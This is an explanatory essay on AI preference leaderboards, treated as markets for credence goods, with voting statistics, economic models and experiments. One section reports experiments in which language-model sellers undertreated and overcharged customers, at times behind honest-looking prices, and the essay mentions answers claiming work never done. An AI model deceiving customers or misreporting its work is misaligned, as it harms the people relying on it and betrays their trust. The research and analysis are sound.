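# Human preference leaderboards as markets for credence goods

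## How voting leaderboards rank AI models, and what a credence good is

A preference leaderboard ranks AI models using people's choices between pairs of answers. The models are the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the people are ordinary visitors to a website who type in a question, read two replies and click on the one they prefer. The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena.

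A credence good is a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using it. The usual examples are medical treatment and car repair. A patient who recovers from an operation still does not know whether they needed it. AI answers are often credence goods too. Someone who asks about a drug, a tax rule or a point of history may get two confident replies that contradict each other and be unable to tell which is right. If that person votes, the leaderboard counts the vote like any other.

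### One vote

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a vote on Arena works. A visitor writes a prompt (a request to a model), and the platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for as many turns as they like, then presses one of four buttons. Two name a winner, one declares a tie, and one rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, to stop people from voting for a brand. For the same reason, Arena's ranking excludes votes from its "Side by Side" mode, where users pick two named models themselves.

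Arena doesn't ask voters for a reason. A vote for A can mean that A was correct, clearer or longer, that it agreed with the voter, or even that it was on the left. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly sampled models, and since 12 May it has also counted the votes from these battles that pick A or B. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and subtracts them from the scores. It can do this because it knows each answer's position on the screen and who made it, but it has no such record of which answer was true.

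Arena began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The public log of its votes starts on 24 April 2023, when a research organisation called LMSYS ran the site. The project later became a company, and it took its present name on 28 January 2026. In the post announcing the change, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. On 22 November 2026 the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, so three and a half years of text votes add up to less than a week of conversations at the January rate. The conversation figure may well include images and video, which have separate leaderboards. The voters are a small and self-selected part of the people who use the site.

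The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Voters need no account and get no payment, ranking or badge. About 89% of the material is in French. The site has published a leaderboard since November 2025, and its makers call the positions indicative and the purpose exploratory and educational.

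They also found that health accounts for 3.2% of prompts and law for 3.5%, while natural science, technology and education together make up 32%, partly because schools and universities use the site a lot. An analysis of the conversations lists learning, advice and looking up information among the main uses. People who ask in order to learn something are, almost by definition, badly placed to judge the answer, so questions that a layperson cannot judge may be more common than the health and law figures alone suggest.

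### From votes to scores

Arena and Compar:IA both turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparisons. It gives each model $m$ a single number $\beta_m$ for its strength, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

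*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains how Arena estimates each model's strength, $\beta$. Each vote becomes one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, 0 for every other model, and a record of which side won. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding ten to every $\beta$ would not change any prediction.

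Because each model has one number, the method can also predict results between models that have never been compared. Suppose A wins two votes for every one it loses to B, and B does equally well against C. The odds multiply, so the method predicts that A will beat C by four to one. This is useful with 427 models, since no site could collect enough votes on every pair. But using one number per model is a strong assumption, because it can't account for a model that beats one rival on charm and loses to another on substance.

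Arena used to call its scores Elo scores, after the rating system in chess, and the published numbers still follow the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R$ is the published score. In the November 2026 table Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came fifteenth with 1,493. The gap is 34 points. Since $10^{-34/400}$ is about 0.82, the chance of a win for the leader is 1/1.82, or 55%. Against the runner-up, 7 points behind, it is 51%. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, it is 78%.

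So the top models' scores are very close, and a small shift in votes can move a model many places. A habit that raised a model's share of votes from 50% to 52% would add about 14 points to its score, enough to lift the fifteenth model level with the fifth. Arena prints a margin of error next to each score, and a range of ranks that fit the data, but those margins cover only random error from sampling votes and do not depend on why people voted as they did.

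The basic regression includes no features of the answers. Arena can add measured differences in length and formatting, an adjustment it calls style control. The adjusted scores predict votes between answers that match on those features. With or without style control, a Bradley-Terry score summarises how often people preferred a model's answers. Whether it also measures their quality depends on what the voters could see.

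### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, as when a shopper looks at the colour of a shirt and tries it on. They can judge an experience good, such as a meal in an unfamiliar restaurant, only by using it. In 1973 *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, added the credence good, whose quality is not revealed by ordinary use and costs extra to check. Car repair is an example. After a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the owner still does not know whether the old part was faulty or whether a cheaper fix would have worked. The owner could find out by paying a second mechanic.

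Economists apply the term to much professional work. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) lists medicine, law, financial advice and accounting. The term also covers label credence goods, which are products with a fixed hidden attribute, such as organic origin. An organic carrot suits every buyer equally well, so the only question is whether it really is organic, whereas a repair or an operation can be done excellently and still be wrong for the particular customer.

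Most products combine search, experience and credence attributes, and a single AI answer can have all three. Suppose a parent asks a model for a script that calculates a child's dose of fever medicine from the child's weight. The layout of the answer is a search attribute, because the parent can see at a glance whether it has headings, comments and a friendly explanation. Whether the script runs is an experience attribute, which the parent learns by running it. Whether the dose per kilogram is correct is a credence attribute. The parent cannot tell by reading the script. Giving the medicine will not reveal it either, because fevers come down on their own and a dose can be somewhat too high or too low without any sign that a parent would notice.

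A pharmacist who read the same script might spot a wrong dose at once, so whether an attribute is a credence attribute depends on the buyer as well as the product. It also depends on how hard the buyer looks, since the parent could take a minute or two to check the dose against the leaflet in the box. The script might also run perfectly on the first ten tries and then fail for a newborn, in which case part of what seemed to be an experience attribute was really a credence attribute.

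In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) sort the qualities of AI services in much the same way. Users can usually observe the price, the interface and the speed. They often cannot observe how reliable the model is, how prone it is to making things up, or what harm an error will do them later, and they do not reliably learn these things by using it. The paper is a theoretical model of competition between two firms, so this sorting is an assumption rather than a finding. The assumption seems reasonable for medical and legal questions, but poor for a request such as a limerick, whose quality is almost entirely a matter of the reader's opinion.

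### The leaderboard as a market

The natural way to apply the economics of credence goods to a leaderboard is to treat developers as sellers and voters as buyers. A voter receives two answers and votes for one. The vote serves as payment, and the developer's rank serves as revenue. Rank is valuable to developers because companies choose models from public leaderboards, as Chen and colleagues note. The votes also feed back into the product. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them build better models. If this reading is right, a developer gains from any trait that wins votes, but gains from accuracy only as far as voters can detect it.

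The comparison is loose in several places, though, and they do not all matter equally.

Voters pay nothing; Arena gets its income from selling evaluations. This rules out one classic abuse, overcharging, but leaves the other, delivering less quality than the buyer needs. It also makes voters less careful than customers, because they lose nothing when they vote for a bad answer, whereas a car owner who picks a bad garage loses money and possibly the car. People who later choose a model by its rank bear the loss, and they never saw the answers that earned that rank.

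Voters do not choose the sellers either. The platform picks the pair and hides the names, so a voter cannot go back to a developer that served them well, as they might go back to an honest mechanic. Compar:IA is a partial exception, because users can select the pair themselves. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the site's data up to July 2026, finds that 19% of the votes with a clear winner came from pairs that users had selected, against 72% from random pairs. Voters do get a free second opinion, which patients rarely have. If the two scripts contain different doses, the parent at least learns that something is wrong, though not which script to trust. If both models make the same mistake, the comparison does not help.

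The difference that probably matters most is that voters often do not act on the answer. A school class comparing two chatbots in a workshop needs the replies only for the comparison, and someone with a real problem can vote before trying the solution. An ordinary market for experience goods corrects itself to some extent, because diners do not return to a bad restaurant. But if voters have not run the code before they vote, it might as well be a credence good as far as the ranking is concerned. In this respect the leaderboard is worse than the markets economists usually study, because voters miss things that a normal customer would find out within the hour.

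An AI answer seems to have features of two kinds of credence good. A doctor examines one patient and then decides what to sell them, and much of the theory is about how that decision goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that an AI platform may not tailor its service to the individual in the same way. A chat model writes a new answer to each prompt, but its developer settled its general reliability months earlier, for all users. The model's overall accuracy therefore looks like the hidden attribute of a label credence good, while the fit of a single answer to one person's problem looks more like a diagnosis.

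### An experiment on algorithmic advice

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) tested whether people really are unable to judge advice from a machine. Their online experiment had 1,263 participants. Each saw a picture of between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds allowed, and guessed the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. They did this sixteen times and earned more the closer their guesses were.

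The algorithm's estimate was always too low because it counted the dots in three small patches near the edge of the picture and scaled up, but the dots were denser in the middle. One group got no further information. A second group got an explanation of how the algorithm worked, a third saw the true number after each round, and a fourth got both.

The group without information kept following the algorithm. *Of Discussions, Beliefs, and Algorithms* (Biermann, 2024), a thesis that contains a later version of the study, reports that in all sixteen rounds the group's average revised guess was closer to the algorithm's number than its average first guess. Some participants remarked afterwards that the estimates seemed low, and at least one thought they were too high. Seeing the true answers reduced the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, from 0.90 to 0.48, or very roughly from a miss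 by a factor of 2.5 to one of 1.6. The explanation made people trust the algorithm less but did not improve their guesses. Their average error was higher, at 1.26, partly because some people typed in absurdly small numbers.

The authors took the behaviour of the first group as evidence that algorithmic advice has traits of a credence good. That description is fair, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In fourteen of the sixteen rounds, the biased algorithm was still closer to the truth than the group's average first guess, so relying on it was mostly sensible. Better evidence comes from people whose first guess already lay between the algorithm's number and the true count. Moving towards the algorithm made their guesses worse, but they did it too. The benefit of feedback is also hard to measure, because the true count from one round is a useful starting point for the next, even for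 someone who has learned nothing about the algorithm.

The authors have since become more cautious. The thesis moves the credence-good reading to an appendix and calls it highly context-specific. The next revision, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), drops the term from its title, and the authors say they hesitate to interpret how far people followed the advice in absolute terms, as opposed to the differences between groups.

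Estimating dots is also very different from comparing two essays on tax law. The experiment had one adviser instead of two, and its advice was a bare number, with no tone or layout to influence people. The closest parallel to a leaderboard is the missing feedback. After a vote, Arena shows the names of the models but not which answer was correct, so voters who want to know have to check for themselves. In the experiment, people who did not see the correct answers kept following a biased adviser for sixteen rounds, even though the task needed no expert knowledge.

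## What economics predicts when buyers cannot judge what they received

The algorithm in the dot-counting experiment gave biased advice but gained nothing when people followed it. Most of the economics of credence goods is about sellers who do gain. By the early 2000s economists had written many models of such markets, and models that looked alike often gave contradictory results. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents one simple model that reproduces many of those results and shows which assumption each depends on.

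### A garage with two repairs

A car won't start. The fault is either minor (it needs oil) or major (it needs a new engine). The owner knows the chance of a major fault, written $h$, but not which fault the car has. Events then run in this order:

1. The mechanic posts a price for a cheap repair, $p_l$, and a price for an expensive one, $p_h$.
2. The owner sees both prices and either brings the car in or goes without a repair.
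3. The mechanic examines the car and learns which fault it has.
4. The mechanic does one of the two repairs and charges one of the two prices.

The expensive repair fixes either fault, while the cheap one fixes only the minor fault. Three of the four combinations of fault and repair leave the owner with a working car. The owner finds out that something went wrong only when a car with a major fault gets the cheap repair. An owner whose car runs cannot tell whether it needed the repair it got.

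The mechanic can cheat by doing a cheap repair for a major fault (undertreatment), doing an expensive repair for a minor fault (overtreatment), or doing a cheap repair but charging for an expensive one (overcharging). Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, whereas overcharging only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, at least until owners start avoiding garages.

A mechanic's behavior depends on what is profitable. The numbers in this example come from an experiment in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). A working car is worth 10 points to the owner, the two repairs cost the mechanic 2 and 6 points, and the two faults are equally likely. Anyone who does not trade gets 1.6 points. Suppose the mechanic posts prices of 6 and 8.

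If nothing restrains the mechanic, the most profitable plan is to do the cheap repair on every car and charge 8, for a profit of 6 each time. Honest work would earn 4 on a minor fault and 2 on a major one. The owner gets 10 − 8 = 2 if the fault was minor and −8 if it was major, an average of −3, so an owner who expects this does not come in. Lower prices do not help. The owner always pays $p_h$ for a repair that works half the time, so the expected gain is $5 - p_h$. This is at least the 1.6 from not trading only if $p_h$ is 3.4 or less. The highest such price in whole points is 3, which leaves the mechanic a profit of 1, also less than the 1.6 from not trading. Nobody trades, although an honest repair would create 6 points of value on average.

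Two rules can restrain the mechanic. Verifiability means the owner can observe and prove which repair the mechanic did, so the mechanic cannot charge for an engine after only adding oil. Liability means the mechanic cannot do the cheap repair when the car needs the expensive one. At prices of 6 and 8, the rules have the following effects.

| Rule in force | Minor fault | Major fault | Mechanic's average profit | Owner's average gain |
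|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Cheap repair for 8 (overcharging) | Cheap repair for 8 (undertreatment and overcharging) | 6 | −3 |
| Verifiability | Cheap repair for 6 | Cheap repair for 6 (undertreatment) | 4 | −1 |
| Liability | Cheap repair for 8 (overcharging) | Expensive repair for 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | Cheap repair for 6 | Expensive repair for 8 | 3 | 3 |

No mechanic overtreats at these prices. When the owner cannot see which repair was done, overcharging is always more profitable than overtreatment, because the owner pays the same and the work costs the mechanic less. Mechanics overtreat only when the owner can verify which repair was done and the expensive repair has the higher markup. At prices of 4 and 9, the markups are 2 and 3, so a mechanic who must charge for the work actually done would put a new engine in every car.

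Verifiability looks weak in the table, but only because of the prices. If the mechanic posts 6 and 10 instead, both repairs earn a profit of 4:

$$p_h - c_h = p_l - c_l$$

where $c_h$ and $c_l$ are the costs of the two repairs. The mechanic now gains nothing from doing the wrong one, and the model assumes that an indifferent mechanic is honest. The owner expects to gain 10 − 8 = 2 and comes in. Since owners can read the mechanic's incentives off the price list, the mechanic has a reason to post equal markups in the first place. Under liability a single price for both repairs achieves the same result. In theory, then, either rule is enough, and the market needs no policing beyond it.

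### What fails without each assumption

That conclusion also assumes homogeneity and commitment. Homogeneity means that all customers have the same chance of a major problem and value a solution equally. Commitment means that a diagnosed customer must accept treatment from the same seller.

When customers are not homogeneous, a seller with market power may set prices that drive some of them away or treat groups differently. In one version of the model, the seller offers an honest diagnosis at a high price to people who probably have a minor problem, and sells everyone else the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. Competition between sellers removes this problem.

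Without commitment, customers can take a diagnosis elsewhere. This is a problem when liability holds but verifiability does not, because everyone then pays a single price and customers with minor problems subsidise the rest. A rival who sells only the cheap repair can attract those customers. With the numbers above, this happens if a diagnosis costs less than 2 points. Garages then specialise, and every owner with a major fault pays for two diagnoses.

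The market can work with either liability or verifiability alone. With neither, sellers deliver the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and the market may collapse. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noted that economists had assumed one or the other in every earlier model, explicitly or implicitly, so they had hardly studied markets with neither.

A preference leaderboard comes close to having neither liability nor verifiability. Nobody penalizes a developer when a wrong answer wins a vote. Verifiability holds in part, because voters see the text they received, but they often cannot see the work behind it. Voters pay nothing, but an answer that says the model checked a source it never opened still earns credit for that work, much as a mechanic might bill for an oil filter he never installed.

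Every answer also competes for the same single vote, whether it took the model one second or ten minutes of searching. This corresponds to a flat price in the garage model, which, without liability, makes the cheap treatment more profitable on every car. The comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because the car owner pays even if the car still does not start, whereas a voter reads the answers first and can vote against one that has visibly failed. A vote therefore works like liability, but only for failures that the voter notices.

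Forcing sellers to report their diagnosis truthfully may not help customers either. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, modelled an expert who is monitored with some probability and, if monitored, must disclose the true result. When the expert sets the prices, closer monitoring generally does not benefit the client, because the expert can raise prices to capture the gain. Developers cannot charge leaderboard voters more in this way, so the objection matters less for a leaderboard than for a clinic.

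### Fixed accuracy as a label

A car owner who has a major fault but gets a cheap repair soon finds out, because the car still won't start. Someone who reads the wrong date for a treaty gets no such sign. A model's general accuracy therefore resembles a label credence good more than a repair. Dulleck and colleagues treat label credence goods as a separate branch of research, in which customers know what they want but observe neither what they got nor how much they benefited. People who ask factual questions likewise know they want a correct answer, and no expert has to diagnose that need.

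When deciding how much to answer, a model is in the mechanic's position because it has to diagnose the need and choose the treatment. Suppose someone asks whether they must pay tax on furniture they sold online. One line may be enough for a person clearing out an attic, but the model would need to ask several questions before answering a person who buys and restores chairs every weekend. A short, confident reply to the chair restorer is undertreatment, and a long essay for the attic owner is overtreatment. Neither user can easily tell which reply they needed.

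Accuracy is partly a choice of treatment too, because many current language models can spend more or less computation on a question, and the extra computation often makes answers to hard questions more accurate. But the garage model's solution, a price list with equal markups, has no obvious equivalent for a fixed attribute, such as whether a language model has learned a particular fact. Buyers of labelled goods instead rely on an outside signal, such as a certifier's mark or a ranking.

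Sellers may then try to influence the signal. *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025) models two firms whose product qualities are fixed after production. Consumers see only a ranking of the two products, and the firms can release information that makes the ranking more or less precise. With no information, each firm is equally likely to rank first.

The worse firm sometimes wants a precise ranking. If consumers see the products as different, the firms no longer have to undercut each other on price, and even the firm ranked second makes a profit. Once consumers differ enough in how much they value quality, this benefit no longer outweighs the harm of being reliably ranked second, and the worse firm starts to release misleading information. Under one assumption about costs, the total amount of information the firms publish does not depend on the products' quality,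 so consumers cannot infer quality from it.

The developer of a weaker model has less reason to want a precise ranking on a leaderboard than in a market with prices. Votes have no price, so the developer has no price competition to escape, and a noisier ranking gives its model a better chance of placing above a stronger one. This inference leaves out that developers charge for their models elsewhere, and that a specialist might gain there from a precise ranking of its speciality.

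### A laboratory test with 936 people

Dulleck and colleagues tested the garage model with 936 students, who earned 14 euros on average. The students played in groups of four sellers and four customers and kept their roles for 16 rounds. In each round sellers posted whole-number prices between 1 and 11, customers decided whether to trade, and the computer showed sellers which treatment their customers needed.

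The experiment switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off in every combination, which made 16 versions of the market. With reputation, customers could recognise a seller they had met before, but did not learn how that seller had treated others. With competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them; otherwise, the computer paired each customer with a seller at random.

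The table gives the efficiency of each market, meaning the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Rule in force | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Reputation and competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

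Liability made by far the largest difference, raising the share of customers who traded in the basic market from 45% to 82%. Part of this effect was built into the design, because the software removed the option of undertreating. Real courts need proof that a treatment was insufficient, which is often impossible to provide.

Verifiability alone did not improve efficiency, although the theory predicts that it should work as well as liability. Sellers posted equal markups in only about 4% of cases. They most often posted prices of 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if sellers were honest but which reward undertreatment. With verifiability alone, 60% of customers with a major problem got the cheap treatment, compared with 53% with no rule.

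Even when sellers charged equal markups, 40% of customers with a minor problem got the expensive treatment. Envy may explain this. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 from either treatment. A customer with a minor problem gets 6 if treated honestly but only 2, the same as the seller, if overtreated. The experimenters argue that some sellers preferred the equal result, even though it hurt the customer and earned the seller nothing extra.

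Not all sellers acted selfishly. With no rule, reputation or competition, the theory predicts no trade, but 27% of sellers gave the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds. Customers trusted sellers too much, earning an average of 1.00 point per round when they could have earned 1.6 by not trading. They also learned slowly, partly because customers with minor problems never discovered that a seller was undertreating. In the next round, 57% of customers traded again after a successful treatment and 32% after an undertreatment.

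When customers could recognise sellers, and so reputation was possible, trade rose from 45% to 63% with neither rule in force. Reputation also reduced overcharging, but not undertreatment. Earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the results differ because customers in the earlier experiments always discovered cheating, while some of their own customers did not.

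Competition lowered prices and brought more customers into the market, but without liability many bought an insufficient treatment. Reputation and competition together, with verifiability added, reached 46%, an improvement but only about half of what liability achieved. The experiment did not test public reputation. Unlike these markets, a leaderboard has a public record that pools millions of experiences, but that record can only contain what customers noticed.

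### Language models as sellers and buyers

Some of the student sellers in the 2011 experiment were honest at their own expense. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) replaced the students with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The costs and values were the same, but each market ran only once, with four sellers competing for four customers. For comparison, Erlei also recruited about 300 human sellers and 300 human customers online.

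Human customers were warier of the AI sellers. With neither rule in force, 66% traded with human sellers and between 44% and 50% with the model, depending on what information the model had received. Their wariness was justified, because the model, which Erlei had instructed to maximise its own side's earnings, always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Each group of four customers earned 3.6 points in total with the basic version of the model, compared with 7.4 with human sellers and 6.4 if none of them had traded. With liability in force, customers traded equally often with humans and with the model, and efficiency was about the same.

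In one variant that is especially relevant to leaderboards, Erlei gave the model 300 records of human sellers' prices and customers' choices. Under verifiability, the model posted prices of 4 and 8, whose equal markups signal honesty, and 67% of customers traded with it, about as many as with human sellers. But it undertreated every customer with a major problem, even though it gained nothing by doing so at those prices. The model learned from customers' choices which prices attracted them, but not the honest conduct they expected at those prices.

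These results depend heavily on the instruction to be selfish, which developers do not normally give. When Erlei instructed the model to maximise the combined payoff of both sides, or to consider only fairness, it behaved much more honestly, though not under every rule. In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When customers could see that goal, efficiency with neither rule in force rose from 52% to 74%, because most customers avoided the selfish models. This worked because the experimenter guaranteed that the stated goal was the real one. These percentages include the money people get from not trading, so they are not comparable with those from 2011.

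When Claude played both roles, no customer traded unless liability was in force. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in single-round markets, with some exceptions. When they let the agents play 16 rounds, prices fell, and the AI customers started trading once prices were low enough, largely ignoring what the price list implied about the seller's incentives. AI sellers with no stated goal undertreated almost every customer with a major problem. Human sellers in the matching 2011 market, with competition but no reputation and neither rule in force, did so 73% of the time. AI sellers told to be fair or to maximise the combined payoff undertreated 2% to 6% of the time.

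Business was also more concentrated than in human markets. In the no-goal market, sellers with any customers served about three of the four, compared with 1.5 in the human market. Verifiability had no reliable benefit, whereas Erlei and Meub describe humans as consistently better off with it. That is true of the competitive markets in the 2011 data, where efficiency rose from 13% to 34% with verifiability, but not of the basic ones, where it fell from 18% to 16%.

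Their efficiency figures are also less reliable than their undertreatment rates. If every customer gets the cheap treatment, each trade creates 3 points of value on average, whatever the price. In the competitive markets without reputation, the no-goal agents created 3.65 points per customer per round with neither rule in force and 2.01 with verifiability, even though undertreatment was near total in both. Much of the gap probably comes from how many major problems the simulation happened to draw. The undertreatment rates do not have this weakness.

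These models chose prices and treatments in a game with explicit instructions rather than writing answers for voters, so the results are only weak evidence of how often a chat model misleads its users. The results do show that AI sellers are not necessarily as honest as the human sellers, whose honesty kept the student markets from collapsing entirely.

### What patients and students reward

In the laboratory, customers could only buy or walk away. On a leaderboard, users give an opinion, as they do on review sites. People have rated doctors and teachers this way for years, and both professions also have some independent measure of how well the work was done.

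*Online physician ratings fail to predict actual performance on measures of quality, value, and peer review* (Daskivich, Houman and colleagues, 2018) compared the ratings of 78 specialists on five websites with their clinical records. The performance score for each specialty drew on measures such as readmissions within 30 days, length of hospital stay, cost and avoidance of unnecessary procedures. Ratings and performance were not significantly associated on any of the five sites. Depending on the site, between 5% and 32% of the doctors in the bottom quarter for performance were also in the bottom quarter for ratings, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

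A sample of 78 doctors is too small to rule out a modest link, and readmission rates are an imperfect measure of a doctor's skill. Patients may also have been rating things that matter to them and that they can judge well, such as whether the doctor listened. Still, the ratings were somewhat consistent: in five of ten comparisons between sites, a doctor's rating on one site significantly predicted the rating on another. Patients seem to have agreed, to some extent, about something other than clinical performance. Millions of votes on a leaderboard could likewise produce a very stable ranking of a quality other than accuracy.

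Student evaluations offer a cleaner test, because a university can measure how much students still know later. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires all students to take certain follow-on courses. A popular professor therefore cannot look effective by attracting better students.

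Professors whose students scored well in the introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but their students then did worse in more advanced courses. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught closely to the exam, while others gave students a deeper understanding that helped only later. The effects were small, with a professor one standard deviation better than average raising introductory scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, but their direction is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings. The evaluations did reflect how much students had learned for the exam, but students gave them before they could know how well the course had prepared them for the next one. Most voters on a leaderboard likewise choose an answer before they have had to rely on it.

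## Which traits a vote rewards when few voters check the facts

When people vote on answers before relying on them, the ranking suffers little if most voters notice errors anyway, but a lot if few do. A simple mathematical model makes this relationship precise. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Arena or any other site.

### Two kinds of voter

Suppose two AI models, A and B, answer the same questions. A writes more attractive answers, and B makes fewer mistakes. The checking rate $r$ is the share of votes in which the voter detects the difference in accuracy and takes it into account. In the remaining votes, the voter judges only visible traits, such as length, layout and tone. Voters who check accuracy still value good presentation as much as the others do.

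Let $s$ be A's lead in style and $a$ its lead in accuracy, both on the Bradley-Terry scale of strength. The logistic function $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a lead into a chance of winning, so A's share of the votes is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = r \cdot S(s + a) + (1 - r) \cdot S(s)$$

Suppose the style gap is 0.4 and the accuracy gap is −2. Voters who don't check the facts judge on style alone and choose A 59.9% of the time. Voters who check would choose B 88% of the time if the two models wrote equally well. Given both gaps, they choose A 16.8% of the time. If one vote in ten comes from someone who checks, A's share is 0.1 × 0.168 + 0.9 × 0.599, or about 55.6%. On Arena's scale that is a lead of 39 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026.

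| Checking rate | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 69 |
| 0.1 | 55.6% | 39 |
| 0.2 | 51.3% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 46.9% | −21 |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | −83 |
| 1 | 16.8% | −278 |

A loses its lead once the checking rate exceeds

$$r^* = \frac{S(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{S(s) - S(s+a)} = \frac{0.099}{0.431} \approx 0.23$$

Making A even less accurate would lower this threshold, but only to a point, because each voter has just one vote, however serious the error they find. If A's answers were so bad that everyone who checked rejected them, A would win $(1-r) \cdot S(s)$ of the votes, which is a majority when $r$ is below about 0.165. At a checking rate of 0.1, A would still win 54%.

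When both gaps are small, the formula is close to

$$P(A \text{ wins}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}(s + r a)$$

so one unit of accuracy is worth only $r$ units of style. At a checking rate of 0.1, a developer needs ten units of accuracy to make up for one unit of style.

Zhang and colleagues' model of two competing AI firms has the same trade-off. Every user notices that the more reliable product is slower, which lowers its perceived value by $\ell$, but only a share $\lambda$ of users recognise its extra reliability, which raises its perceived value by $v$. Its average perceived advantage is therefore $\lambda v - \ell$, which is positive only if $\lambda > \ell/v$. For the voting example, this rule gives a threshold of 0.4/2 = 0.2, close to the exact 0.23.

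A single checking rate for the whole leaderboard can mislead, because the result also depends heavily on whether voters check the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose voters check 40% of the time on half of the questions and never on the other half, for an average of 20%. If A is two units less accurate on every question, it wins 51.3% of the votes, as in the table. But if all of A's extra errors are on the questions that nobody checks, it wins 59.9%, the same as with no checking.

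### Where developers put their effort

So far the two models' qualities have been fixed, but developers can change them. Economists study such choices with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) rewards another (the agent) for work it can only partly observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines agents with several tasks, such as teachers who are paid according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills in the test.

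In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous and pays attention to detail. Suppose that, apart from pay, the contractor doesn't care which of these an hour of effort goes to. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor will then put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. This result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus. The equivalent advice for a leaderboard operator would be not to rank models by votes at all, unless the operator can find another way to reward accuracy.

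A leaderboard does reward accuracy a little, through the voters who check. Suppose a developer has $T$ weeks to improve its model and starts level with a rival that stands still. A week spent on polish adds $k_s$ to the style gap, and a week spent on accuracy adds $k_a$ to the accuracy gap. If $q$ of the weeks go to accuracy, the developer's share of the votes is

$$W(q) = r \cdot S\big(k_s(T-q) + k_a q\big) + (1-r) \cdot S\big(k_s(T-q)\big)$$

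Moving a little time from polish to accuracy, starting from none, changes this share in proportion to $r k_a - k_s$. Each further week moved is worth less than the one before, so if the first does not pay, none does. The developer therefore spends nothing on accuracy whenever

$$r \le \frac{k_s}{k_a}$$

If a week of work improves style and accuracy equally, this condition holds whatever share of voters check the facts, because every voter responds to style but only those who check respond to accuracy.

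Suppose ten weeks are available, with $k_s = 0.1$ and $k_a = 0.4$. Accuracy is now four times as easy to improve as style, and the threshold is a checking rate of 0.25. At a checking rate of 0.1, ten weeks of work on style win 73% of the votes, while ten weeks of work on accuracy win only 55%, even though 98% of the voters who check would prefer the result. At a rate of 0.4, about three of the ten weeks go to accuracy under the best plan.

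With these numbers and a checking rate of 0.1, each developer still does best to spend all its time on polish, however its rival responds. They split the votes evenly, as they would have if both had worked on accuracy, but users get worse answers. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar outcome in their market with prices, where both firms can settle on the less reliable technology even though society would be better off if one of them switched.

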